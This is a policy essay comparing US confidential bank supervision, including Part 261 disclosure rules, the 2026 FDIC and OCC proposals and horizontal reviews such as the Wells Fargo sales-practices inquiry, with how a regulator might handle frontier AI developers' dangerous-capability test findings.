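# Confidential bank supervision as a model for handling AI capability findings

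## Bank supervision and the problem of AI capability findings

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by public officials who read the banks' internal records, judge how safely each operates and can order changes. In the United States it dates from the early nineteenth century, and supervisors have long kept their findings from depositors, investors and other banks. A supervisor who oversees several rivals therefore knows things about each that the others do not, and can act on what comparing them reveals.

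Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, some of which could help a user break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Before a rule can treat these companies alike, somebody has to compare their test results, but the companies have commercial and legal reasons not to do this among themselves.

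### What a bank supervisor does

Bank supervisors look for breaches of the law, as police do, and check records, as auditors do before giving an opinion that outsiders rely on, but most of their work is ongoing oversight. The law professor Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, describes dedicated teams that each monitor a single large bank continuously and talk to its officials about matters that no statute or regulation mentions. Most of what these teams tell the bank has no binding legal force, but the bank usually complies.

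Even supervisors disagree about how closely their work resembles policing. At the conference recorded in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), the historian Peter Conti-Brown recalled an argument between Senator Elizabeth Warren and William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Warren wanted supervisors to be "cops on the beat", while Dudley thought of them as fire wardens, who put out the fire before asking who was smoking. Conti-Brown thinks that the law allows both approaches and that supervisors choose between them.

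Rules alone are not enough because, as Tarullo explains, nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure, which is what the rules aim to limit. An environmental agency can measure a factory's emissions, but bank regulators have to set limits on stand-ins such as capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Supervisors then have to notice when a bank meets those limits but is still dangerous. Three sizeable banks failed in the spring of 2023, starting with Silicon Valley Bank, and with one possible exception they appear to have complied with the applicable requirements for most of the period that official reviews covered.

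The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* sets out how supervisors respond to problems of increasing severity. Examiners record minor shortcomings as observations. A deficiency that threatens the bank's soundness, or breaks a law, leads to a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential written finding in which the supervisor tells the board and management what is wrong and what a sound state would be. More significant deficiencies, which the bank must correct as a priority, lead to a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the problem is serious enough, the supervisor can lower the bank's rating, which is also confidential, or start a formal enforcement action. Tarullo lists higher deposit insurance premiums among the consequences of a low rating, along with a duty to seek approval before changing directors or senior managers. More severe responses include orders to stop a practice,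 the removal of officers and fines. The most severe are the loss of deposit insurance and the closure of the bank.

Bank supervisors gained intermediate enforcement powers late. The National Banking Act of 1863 allowed the Comptroller of the Currency to close a bank that broke the statute, but gave him few lesser powers. If a bank was imprudent but within the law, he could demand a change but could not legally enforce it. Congress authorized orders to stop unsafe practices and the removal of bank officials in 1966, and added civil fines in 1978. An AI regulator whose only power was to forbid a model's release would be in roughly the same position as the Comptroller in 1863, with a remedy too drastic for most of its cases.

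Several agencies supervise banks in the United States. State governments chartered and supervised banks first, and still do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and the state banks that have joined it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which dates from the 1930s, insures deposits and can withdraw that insurance. Conti-Brown concedes that nobody starting afresh would design this system, and most countries that copied American supervision did not copy its division among agencies. He defends the division by arguing that agencies with different concerns notice different things.

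### Why examinations are secret

Comptroller John J. Knox wrote in 1881 that the "report of the examiner is confidential" and "in no sense a certificate of the good condition of the bank". He added that in many instances examiners had found a bank's capital impaired and the bank had made up the shortfall without the public knowing. Gorton and Zhang (2025), in *Why Financial Crises Recur*, quote Knox to show that the secrecy grew out of experience with runs, in which depositors who hear bad news all try to withdraw at once. *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, published in Banking Perspectives, also traces the secret examination to a time when a rumour could empty a bank.

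In the nineteenth century, rival banks also inspected one another. Government examinations had a poor reputation, and clearinghouses, private associations of large banks that settled cheques among themselves, ran their own. Members learned a great deal about each other that was never made public. In a panic, Gorton and Zhang report, the clearinghouse ordered its members to stop publishing individual balance sheets, published only the combined figures, and lent in secret to members in trouble. Members had a strong reason to inspect honestly, because in a crisis they effectively merged into one entity and the strong banks had to clear the cheques of the weak ones. AI developers have no such common liability, which makes the clearinghouse a weaker precedent for mutual inspection among them.

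Clearinghouses faded after Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, and government examinations took over. Courts have since given two justifications for keeping those examinations secret. The first is the fear of runs, which is still relevant. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank told its shareholders that it planned to raise capital and sell assets, and depositors withdrew $42 billion the following day. The second is candour, because a bank that expects its examiner's findings to appear in a lawsuit will tell the examiner less. Courts have spoken of a "chilling effect" on the relationship between them.

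Some critics think too much stays hidden, despite both justifications. In Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, Conti-Brown argues that secrecy harms customers and investors, since supervisors may know of practices that hurt customers, or of weaknesses that affect the share price, without disclosing them. He would release old records after a delay of years. In a related complaint from the banks' side, the lawyer Margaret Tahyar (2019) told the Senate Banking Committee that the core of the confidentiality framework dates from the late 1960s, and that the zone of secrecy and discretion had expanded vastly after the financial crisis.

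The fear of runs, historically the main reason for keeping bank supervision confidential, hardly applies to AI, because a developer has customers and investors but no depositors who can make it fail in a day. The other reason, candour, applies at least as strongly as it does to banks, because a developer knows far more about its model than any official could find out unaided.

### Capability findings and threshold rules

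The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several of the leading developers, defines "capabilities of concern" on its *Information Sharing* page as those with the potential to cause large-scale harm to society. Its examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act autonomously. A capability finding is a test result indicating that a model can or cannot do something of this sort.

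Such a result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Suppose a law sets a capability threshold that a model meets if it breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. Developer A gives its model plain instructions, and the model fails all 20 attempts. A's testers then let the model run code, give it more time and train it on hacking exercises, and it succeeds 12 times out of 20. The capability finding is the 12 successes together with the method that produced them. Developer B reports 3 successes out of 20 from a simpler set-up. B's model may be weaker, or B may have tried less hard, and the two scores alone aren't enough to determine which. Someone who could see both companies' methods could ask B to repeat the test using A's method.

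This puts the AI regulator in a position similar to a bank supervisor's. A dangerous capability, like a bank's risk of failure, cannot be measured directly. Officials infer it from a test, and a model that passes under one procedure may fail under another.

A threshold rule is a legal duty that takes effect when a model reaches a capability threshold. It can bind only that model's developer, so that company A must, for example, restrict its model to vetted users. Or it can bind the whole industry, so that A's finding also obliges company B to restrict comparable models. The choice affects how thoroughly companies test their models. If the rule binds only the developer, the company with the best testers is the first to lose sales, and B has a reason not to improve its simple testing set-up. An industry-wide rule removes that particular penalty for diligence, but B must then accept a restriction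 based on evidence it has not seen.

The argument for binding all developers rests on how closely they follow one another. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trailed closed ones on cyber capabilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Developers catch up partly through distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a new model with strong cyber capabilities to a limited group of trusted partners first. The Just Security article points out that such restraint is weak when each company practises it alone, because if several companies have comparable models, a copyist may need access to only one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has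 called for regulation that covers all American frontier companies, partly because it would bind unwilling ones. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him and objects that heavy rules would strangle new companies and protect large ones like his own.

An industry-wide rule needs evidence to pass between companies, but capability findings are risky to share. A finding reveals how far a company's research has progressed. It can also be dangerous in itself, which is seldom true of a bank examination. News that a model has reached a capability shows other developers that it can be done, and the elicitation method may show them how.

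### The antitrust obstacle to direct exchange

Competition law gives developers another reason to keep quiet. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and ProMarket notes the Justice Department's position that exchanging information can violate it even when no price-fixing results. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats technical warnings about attacks and vulnerabilities as comparatively safe, following a 2014 policy statement that covered cybersecurity. Discussing model capabilities, release timing and training investment is riskier. Capability findings belong in this second group, since a company that learns how far a rival has progressed also learns how fast it needs to move.

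An agreement to hold models back is legally riskier than talk. Just Security warns that a court could see a coordinated delay as a restraint on output, which is potentially illegal whatever the motive. Even when courts weigh the circumstances, safety justifications tend to fare poorly. Just Security's authors helped shape a bill on the subject and support it, so their analysis should be read with some care, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reaches much the same conclusion. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt good-faith exchanges about listed AI security risks. According to Just Security, it also covers coordinated delays if the companies notify the Justice Department beforehand.

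Many competition specialists think the fear of antitrust liability is overdone. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, holds that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and that no exemption is necessary. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October 2026, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. Such guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, and Legal 500's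 *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) already reports a private lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow their work.

Companies act on this fear whether or not it is justified, though they do share some information directly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies pooling information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. Yet the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from having a conversation about how to counter distillation. If lawyers stop rivals from discussing a common defence against copying, they are unlikely to let them discuss what each company's model can build.

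A supervisor acting under a statute would avoid much of this difficulty. Each developer would report to an official because the law required it, and any restriction would come from the rule, so competitors would have nothing to agree on. But a supervisor who relayed one developer's results and release plans to another would cause the exchange that the companies' lawyers are trying to prevent. The OECD considers it an unsettled question in competition law how to allocate responsibility when third parties structure or pass on competitors' information, though it is referring to platforms and data intermediaries rather than public supervisors.

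### Three flows of information

The proposal to borrow from banking involves three flows of information: from the firm to the supervisor, from the supervisor to other firms, and from the supervisor to the public. It depends on whether the firm can tell the supervisor enough, and the supervisor can tell other firms and the public little enough, for a threshold rule to bind rival developers fairly without spreading the capability it is meant to contain.

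Banks must give their supervisors a wide range of information. Examiners monitor the largest firms continuously and typically complete several examinations of each in a year. Disclosure by AI developers has so far been largely voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that a developer may brief an agency on a novel capability, in an exchange "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". Just Security describes a recent executive order that calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. Under such arrangements, a developer can withhold a finding it dislikes.

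Less information flows from the supervisor to the other firms. When the Federal Reserve examines the same subject at several large banks, it now gives the results, including comparisons across firms, in confidence to the banks that took part. An AI supervisor could tell B nothing about A, warn B that some developer has reached the threshold, or give B the test method without A's score. Telling B nothing is hard under an industry-wide rule, because B can infer from the order to restrict its own models that some developer has reached the threshold, and with only a few frontier developers, B can probably guess which one.

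Bank supervisors mostly give the public totals. The Federal Reserve disclosed that the eight largest and most complex American banking groups had 121 MRAs outstanding at the end of 2025, including those that required immediate attention. That is an average of about 15 each, but readers can't tell how many any one group had. A similar total for three or four AI developers would hide much less, and even an announcement that an unnamed model had passed a threshold would reach foreign developers and would-be attackers. Secrecy also has a drawback. The partners who received early access to Anthropic's model used it to strengthen their defences, but other organisations can't prepare for a capability they haven't been told about.

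## What banks may not disclose: the rules on confidential supervisory information

American banks may not publish what their examiners conclude about them, and may share it with only a short list of recipients. The Federal Reserve's rule is Part 261 of the federal banking regulations, *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). It applies to the banks and holding companies that the Federal Reserve supervises, the Federal Reserve's own staff, and anyone else who obtains the information. The OCC and the FDIC have separate rules for their own findings, and both proposed loosening them in the summer of 2026.

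### What the definition covers

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is nonpublic information that falls under the bank examination exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the statute that lets anyone request federal records. Under Part 261, it includes whatever the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in supervising a bank, investigating it or enforcing the law against it, as well as "any information derived from or related to such information". Examples include examination reports, supervisory assessments, letters between the Federal Reserve and a bank, and investigative requests for documents, so a bank can't announce what investigators have asked to see.

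When the Federal Reserve revised these rules, one commenter said the phrase "related to" in the definition of confidential supervisory information was vague and potentially too broad. The Federal Reserve Board (2020) kept the phrase because it had always been in the definition and the Board knew of no problems with it in practice. That isn't much reassurance, because a regulator wouldn't notice if a bank stayed silent out of caution. The OCC (2026) has since concluded that its own broad definition, together with a reference to criminal penalties, discouraged banks from working out for themselves what the rules covered, and even from asking permission to disclose.

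The rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI) protect a document's content wherever the document is. Any portion that "contains or would reveal" CSI is also CSI, so if one paragraph of a lawyer's memo quotes an examiner, that paragraph is confidential but the rest may not be. Final enforcement orders that the law requires the agency to publish are not CSI.

CSI also remains the Federal Reserve's property, even in the bank's own files. Unless the rules provide otherwise, nobody who holds it may use it for an unauthorized purpose or disclose it without written permission from the Board's General Counsel.

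### The bank's facts and the supervisor's finding

Part 261 lets a bank disclose documents that it prepared for its own business purposes, provided they are in its own possession and contain no CSI. The copies that the Federal Reserve holds are still confidential. The OCC gives the example of a business plan, which is an ordinary company document on the bank's computers, while the copy that the bank gives its examiners is CSI. Without this exclusion, a large bank could publish very little, because its examiners have seen most of its important records.

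The rules are less clear about a document that a bank writes because of a finding but that never mentions it. A commenter asked the Federal Reserve Board to settle this in 2020, but the Board declined, preferring that banks and their supervisors decide case by case. The OCC's proposal is more specific. The restrictions would not apply to information that a bank created or collected for its own business purposes and holds itself, as long as the bank did not prepare it for a regulator in response to supervision or enforcement and did not include or summarize any regulator's feedback in it.

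An invented example shows what a bank may and may not disclose under Part 261. The treasurer of Harbour Bancorp, a listed company that the Federal Reserve supervises, has written a memo to the directors.

| Line in the memo | May Harbour publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Deposits fell 6 per cent last quarter, to $47 billion." | Yes | Harbour compiled the figure to run its business. |
| "We estimate that a two-point rise in interest rates would cost us $1.8 billion on our bonds." | Yes | The estimate is Harbour's own, although the examiners' copy is CSI. |
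| "On 4 March examiners issued an MRA on our interest-rate risk." | No | This is a supervisor's finding. |
| "They think our $1.8 billion estimate is too low." | No | The number is Harbour's, but the opinion of it is the examiners'. |
| "The attached table of large deposits answers their request of 12 March." | No | The request is CSI, and Harbour made the table for the examiners. |
| "We will sell $3 billion of long-term bonds by September." | Probably | This is a business decision, but Harbour made it after a finding and would be wise to ask. |
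| "The sale should resolve the MRA." | No | The sentence reveals the finding. |
| "The Federal Reserve's published order of 2 May limits our dividend." | Yes | The law requires the agency to publish the order. |

Harbour could still publish the deposit balances in the attached table if it took them from its ordinary records, subject to its customers' privacy. But it can't publish the selection the examiners asked for, because that would show what worried them.

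### The duty to inform investors

A listed company has to tell its investors about matters important to the value of its shares, and an examiner's finding may well be one. Harbour can publish its estimate of a $1.8 billion loss but can't add that the examiners think it is too low. If its managers come to agree with the examiners, they can publish a higher estimate as their own. They can also refrain from boasting about Harbour's risk management. But if they still disagree, investors will see only the lower figure and won't know that anyone disputes it.

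Commenters raised this problem during the 2020 revision. One asked for permission to disclose CSI whenever a bank determined that securities law required it. The Federal Reserve Board did not adopt this, saying that the question needed more thought and a consistent answer from all the banking agencies. Another commenter proposed limiting CSI to information that the Board had marked as confidential and that the public would misinterpret. The Board rejected this, saying that it would conflict with the examination exemption and harm candour, and that the Board had no objective way to measure what the public would understand.

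Under the 2026 proposals, the FDIC would let a bank inform a shareholder who owns more than half of its voting stock, and the OCC is considering the same. Neither agency proposes an exception for ordinary investors.

### Who may receive CSI

Under Part 261, a bank may share CSI with its directors, officers and employees, and with those of its affiliates, when this is "necessary or appropriate for business purposes". It may also share CSI with its outside lawyers and auditors when they need it for their services. Any contractors the lawyers or auditors use must agree in writing to keep the information confidential and to use it only for the work they were hired to do.

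Banks may disclose confidential supervisory information to consultants, technology companies and other service providers only under stricter conditions. The provider must have a written contract with the bank, need the information to provide its services, and accept the same limits on use and further disclosure. The bank must also keep a written record of these disclosures and show it to the Federal Reserve on request.

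A bank often answers to several agencies, and may want to give one of them an internal document that discusses another's findings. If the document contains the Federal Reserve's CSI, the bank's Federal Reserve contact must agree before the bank sends it to the FDIC, the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or its state supervisor. The contact must first decide that the other agency has a legitimate supervisory or regulatory interest.

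The Federal Reserve can also send CSI to those agencies without a request. It may give CSI to the Attorney General and the Department of Housing and Urban Development to enforce equal credit and fair housing laws, and to the Departments of Labor and the Treasury under employee benefits law. Other agencies requesting CSI, including the police, must explain in writing why they can't get the information elsewhere and promise not to pass it on.

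Rival banks, prospective buyers and investors are not on the list. They can apply to the General Counsel but must show a substantial need that outweighs the need for confidentiality.

### Requests from the public and from courts

Without Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, a journalist or competitor could get around these restrictions by requesting an examination report from the agency. The exemption lets agencies that supervise financial institutions withhold anything "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that they prepare or use. It applies only to requests under the Act, so someone who sues a bank can still demand documents through the court.

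In court, the supervisor relies on the bank examination privilege, a rule of evidence that protects communications between examiners and banks. The Federal Reserve Board describes the privilege's key purpose as preserving candour between the two. The privilege belongs to the agency rather than the bank, so a bank can't waive it by showing a judge a favourable report.

Under Part 261, a bank that receives a subpoena for CSI must notify the General Counsel, explain the rules to the court, appear when required and respectfully decline to hand anything over. Even if the court orders it to comply, the bank must keep declining unless the Federal Reserve gives permission or the order comes from a federal court that has given the Federal Reserve a chance to object. A litigant who wants the material must apply to the General Counsel, describe it narrowly, show that it is relevant and unavailable elsewhere,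 and promise to seek a court order that keeps it confidential.

A party that shows a privileged document to outsiders may lose the right to withhold it later. Part 261 therefore states that a disclosure under its rules waives none of the Federal Reserve's privileges. The OCC's proposal has a similar clause, which it justifies on the ground that recipients share the OCC's interest in effective supervision. That reasoning is convincing when the recipient is another bank supervisor, but less so for a possible merger partner, whose main interest is in whether to buy the bank and at what price.

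Part 261 sets no penalty of its own for an improper disclosure. The OCC's current rule refers to section 641 of the federal criminal code, which punishes the misappropriation of government property with a fine or prison. The OCC now wants to remove that reference, partly because recent court decisions have made it unclear when the section applies. It could still refer a case to the Justice Department, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. The law firm Sidley argues in *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) that the proposal would nevertheless require greater vigilance.

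### From the 2020 rule to the 2026 proposals

Under the Federal Reserve's current rule, which took effect on 15 October 2020, banks no longer need approval to share CSI with consultants and other service providers. The rule also adopted the OCC's more permissive standard for sharing within a banking group. Commenters asked the Board to let banks in the same horizontal review exchange their results, a request that bears more directly on AI. The Board refused, saying that competitors might misuse market-sensitive information and that a bank might misapply advice examiners had tailored to another bank's risks.

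The FDIC's rules are stricter than the Federal Reserve's. A bank needs approval for almost any disclosure beyond its own directors, officers and employees, even to its auditor. *Disclosure of Information* (2026), which the FDIC proposed on 25 June, would let banks share CSI with affiliates for business purposes without approval. With a confidentiality agreement, they could also share it with lawyers, auditors, service providers, a majority shareholder and people to whom they had offered a senior executive post. A bank considering a merger could inform up to three potential partners in five years, or more once it had signed a deal.

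The OCC followed in August. Its current rule already lets banks inform their lawyers and auditors. The proposal lists six disclosures that would need no approval:

- to affiliates;
- to service providers incorporated in the United States;
- to a candidate for a senior executive post, one at a time for each vacancy;
- to as many as three potential merger partners;
- to those partners' US-based lawyers and consultants;
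- to non-profit organizations, including trade associations, that combine anonymized data from many banks.

Most of these recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the OCC could enforce in court. Merger partners would also have to keep any reference to CSI out of their contracts. The OCC fears that buyers would otherwise make a deal depend on a rating, and that examiners would then come under pressure to change it.

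Both agencies would usually end secrecy after 25 years, but they would apply the limit differently. The FDIC would let banks themselves disclose information that old, unless it told them otherwise and as long as they obeyed privacy and trade secret laws. The OCC would apply the limit to its own answers to freedom-of-information requests, releasing a record that old unless an exemption applied and it had good cause to withhold the record, such as personal details in it. By then, the OCC argues, most of the people involved have left and most of the criticisms no longer apply. These changes would partly meet Conti-Brown's proposal to release old records, but 25 years is too long a wait to help anyone judge how supervisors handled a recent failure.

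Neither proposal was final in the latest accounts. Comments on both were due by 5 October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Two weeks later, *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues* (Meyerson and Allexon, 2026) still described the OCC's text as a proposal.

### Arguments for and against loosening

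The case for loosening the rules is mostly practical. A buyer that can't see a bank's supervisory problems may take on ones it lacks the skill to fix, and a consultant can't help correct a deficiency without knowing what it is. The OCC adds that companies are already tempted to get around the rules because they need CSI in merger talks. Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in January 2026 that broad secrecy can prevent the coordination that makes banking safer. The ICBA (2026), a trade association of community banks, says it advocated the FDIC's changes.

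The FDIC estimates that its proposal would save the whole industry only a little under $20,000 a year in paperwork. The agency received about 2,900 requests to disclose confidential information in ten years, and it estimates that the proposal would have made 655 of them unnecessary. It expects larger gains from removing delays, which can average up to two weeks, and from useful disclosures that banks don't currently attempt, but it has no data to estimate either.

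The case against the proposal is that regulators would have less control over the information. Each new recipient could leak it, and leaks could start bank runs or make banks less candid with supervisors. The OCC shares these fears, and its *Bank Supervision* (2026), Bulletin 2026-37, which accompanied the proposal, treats candid exchange as the foundation of effective supervision. The FDIC expects little extra risk, because it has routinely approved such disclosures and most of the recipients have their own reasons to protect the bank. But an FDIC official reviewed each of those requests before it was approved, and the proposal would end that review.

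The CSBS (2026), which represents state supervisors, has a narrower objection. It warned the FDIC that banks might mistake a state agency's confidential information for the FDIC's and disclose it without authority, and it asked for changes to the rule to prevent this. An AI developer that reported to several regulators could make the same mistake.

Both agencies also raised the possibility of pooling CSI across banks. The FDIC asked what safeguards would prevent antitrust problems and stop readers from identifying the bank behind an anonymous figure. The OCC asked whether one bank should be able to give CSI directly to another under a confidentiality agreement and send the OCC a copy within 15 days. It worried that banks might press each other to disclose and would then be less frank with their examiners. The Federal Reserve Board refused to allow this kind of direct exchange in 2020, and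 the OCC has so far only invited comments on the idea.

### The same wording applied to an AI developer

If Congress copied Part 261 and replaced "supervised financial institution" with "frontier developer", developers could still share their own test results. Developer A, from the earlier example, ran its hacking test for its own purposes and keeps the record of 12 successes in 20 attempts on its own computers. The score and the elicitation method would both be A's business information, so A could publish them or, as far as antitrust law allowed, send them to developer B. Only the copy that A gave the regulator would be confidential.

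If the regulator then concluded that A's model had reached the threshold, that conclusion would be CSI. A could share it with its employees, lawyers and auditors, and with a cloud provider that needed to know, but not with its customers, its investors or B. Like Harbour with its bond sale, A could probably announce that it was restricting the model to vetted users, but not that a regulator's finding had led it to do so.

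This division makes sense for banks because investors need a bank's own figures, while disclosing the supervisor's opinion might start a run or make the bank less candid. For AI, the more dangerous information is often the elicitation method, which the developer created and could still publish if the same rule applied. To stop such methods from spreading, a legislature would also have to restrict the developer's own records, which Part 261 deliberately avoids doing to banks.

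The copied rule would also make secrecy depend on who asked for the test. If the regulator ordered A to run it again, the new result would be CSI from the start because A would be producing it for its supervisor. A developer that wanted to advertise its model's abilities could test before the order came, while one that feared bad publicity could wait for the order and cite the rule as its reason for saying nothing. Congress could remove this incentive by making secrecy depend on what a result contains, regardless of who requested it.

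A 25-year limit would not suit some capability findings. The finding that A's model has passed a threshold may stop being sensitive within a year, as other developers catch up, while a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon might still be dangerous after 25 years.

The regulator would be freer than A to inform B. Part 261 preserves the Federal Reserve's authority to make disclosures beyond those it lists, so an AI regulator with the same power could give B the test method, or tell it that some developer had reached the threshold, while A remained silent. But it could not rely on Exemption 8 to refuse a request from the public, because that exemption covers only agencies that supervise financial institutions. Unless Congress wrote an equivalent, the regulator would need other grounds for withholding its findings, such as trade secrets or national security classification.

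## Horizontal reviews: how supervisors compare rival banks

Bank supervisors compare rivals through horizontal reviews, which *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025) defines as examinations of one topic at several banks at once. Examining one bank can show that its estimate of future losses is poorly supported. A horizontal review can also show that five similar banks expect far larger losses, which gives supervisors a reason to recheck the first bank's estimate. An AI regulator would need a similar comparison to work out whether developer B's 3 successes in 20 attempts came from a weaker model or a weaker test.

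### How a review proceeds

Supervisors start a horizontal review by choosing a subject and a group of banks. In late 2009, for example, the Federal Reserve began a review of bankers' bonuses, which it described publicly in *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011). Before the financial crisis, a banker who made risky loans could bring in more revenue than a cautious colleague, and earn a larger bonus, long before anyone knew whether the borrowers would repay. The Federal Reserve picked 25 large banking groups, about a third of them foreign, because they used bonuses extensively and their mistakes were more likely to damage the wider financial system.

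Every bank then receives a similar request for information, since answers to different questions are hard to compare. In the bonus review, the banks handed over their internal pay policies and assessed themselves against guidance that the regulators had written for all of them.

Examination teams check those answers at each bank. More than 150 people from the Federal Reserve and other agencies worked on the bonus review, including the permanent team assigned to each bank, special on-site teams, economists and lawyers. They met senior executives and the directors responsible for pay. At some banks they also examined the trading and mortgage-lending businesses to see how the written policies worked in practice.

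Separate teams may judge the same practice differently, so a central panel has to compare their conclusions before the banks receive them. If one team calls undocumented bonus decisions a deficiency and another accepts them, the panel can ask both for their evidence and apply one standard. Arrangements vary between reviews. At the Federal Reserve, according to Barr, examiners at the regional Reserve Banks do most of the day-to-day supervision, while staff at the Board in Washington work on horizontal reviews and consistent policy.

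Supervisors then tell each bank privately what they think of it. The Federal Reserve had delivered a first round of assessments by June 2010, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Final guidance issued on incentive compensation* (2010). The pay consultancy McLagan (2011) reported that the banks received further letters in March and April 2011 pressing them to comply by the end of that year. The banks wrote plans for correcting their weaknesses, and supervisors commented on the plans and used them to measure progress.

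Sometimes the supervisors also publish an anonymous summary. In October 2011 the Federal Reserve reported that no bank had begun the review with a well-developed way of adjusting bonuses for risk, and that banks now deferred, on average, more than 60 per cent of senior executives' bonuses. It declined to compare individual banks, saying that their practices varied and were changing so fast that a snapshot could mislead. The law firm Davis Polk found the report "highly general", but thought it might help any company designing a bonus scheme, including those outside banking.

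### How a lesson travels without a name

In an invented example, the Federal Reserve asks Harbour Bancorp and five rivals what share of their deposits customers would withdraw if interest rates rose by two percentage points. Harbour answers 5 per cent, and its rivals answer 4, 5, 6, 8 and 15 per cent. Northgate, which answered 15, had studied how its own customers behaved the last time rates rose. The other five banks had reused an old industry average with small adjustments.

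| Who | What they learn from the review |
|---|---|
| The supervisor | Every bank's name, figure and method |
| Harbour | Its 5 per cent is near the bottom of a range from 4 to 15, and it must base its estimate on its own customers |
| Northgate | Its 15 per cent is the highest of the six, and its method is sound |
| The public, including other banks | Some banks rely on outdated averages, and studying one's own customers works better |

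Harbour can now copy Northgate's method without knowing whose it was. The 15 per cent figure is harder to disguise, because Harbour's treasurer may know which rival has been unusually cautious. For banks, the method is the useful part and is also safer to share than the figure. An AI regulator couldn't count on this, because the method used to elicit a capability may be the most dangerous part of the finding.

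### Reviews that began with one firm

Two well-documented reviews began with trouble at a single company and then expanded to cover the industry. One started with a bank that had mistreated its customers but was in no danger of closing, and the other with a client of several banks.

In 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million because its employees had opened accounts without customers' authorization. The OCC then examined sales practices at more than 40 large and midsize banks to find out whether the problem was widespread. According to American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses*, the head of the OCC, Joseph Otting, testified that the agency had reviewed 500 million to 600 million accounts opened over three years. About 10,000 were unauthorized, or roughly one in every 50,000 to 60,000. Wells Fargo alone had about 3.5 million potentially unauthorized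 accounts. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since one includes accounts that were only potentially unauthorized, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Otting concluded that the problem was not systemic.

The OCC found the conditions that had produced the Wells Fargo scandal at other banks. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), Otting told lawmakers that some banks gave employees credit for opening accounts that customers never fully activated. Some also gave credit for accounts that employees funded with money from another account at the same bank. Wells Fargo's incentives had worked the same way. This is fairly good evidence that supervisors can catch a shared weakness by comparing banks, before it does as much damage elsewhere.

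The public learned little of this from the OCC. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that the agency would not name the banks and that "exam findings are not released". According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo not alone*, a PwC consultant said the OCC had issued 252 MRAs to individual banks, and five more to the whole industry that he or she would not describe. The 252 MRAs come to about six per bank. American Banker's *Credit cards draw regulators’ focus in review of unauthorized accounts* later reported, based on an OCC document, that credit cards, rather than bank accounts, were the most frequently identified source of unauthorized accounts.

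The Economist's *Other American banks may have misbehaved as Wells Fargo did. Which ones?* describes how quietly the inquiry ended. The OCC wrote to several banks on 4 June 2018 and sent the letters to Congress a week later, and the public knew of the inquiry only because American Banker had reported it. Eight Democratic senators complained that customers and investors could not tell whether Wells Fargo's misconduct was an industry-wide problem. An opinion article in American Banker argued that a count of MRAs doesn't show whether the problems were procedural or had seriously harmed consumers. Levitt and Hamilton's *Wells Fargo Consumer Abuses Not an Industrywide Issue, OCC Says* reports the OCC's assurances that it had found weaknesses in policies and controls at certain banks and that most had fixed them, but outsiders could not check either claim.

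The other review followed the default of Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm, on 26 March 2021. Archegos had made large bets on a few technology and media companies, and its collapse cost several large banks, mostly outside the United States, more than $10 billion. The Federal Reserve and other regulators then assessed the banks that dealt with such funds. In a letter of 10 December, the Federal Reserve (2021) described banks that had accepted incomplete and unverified information from a fund about its strategy, largest positions and dealings with others. Some had also signed contracts that prevented them from demanding more collateral as the fund became riskier.

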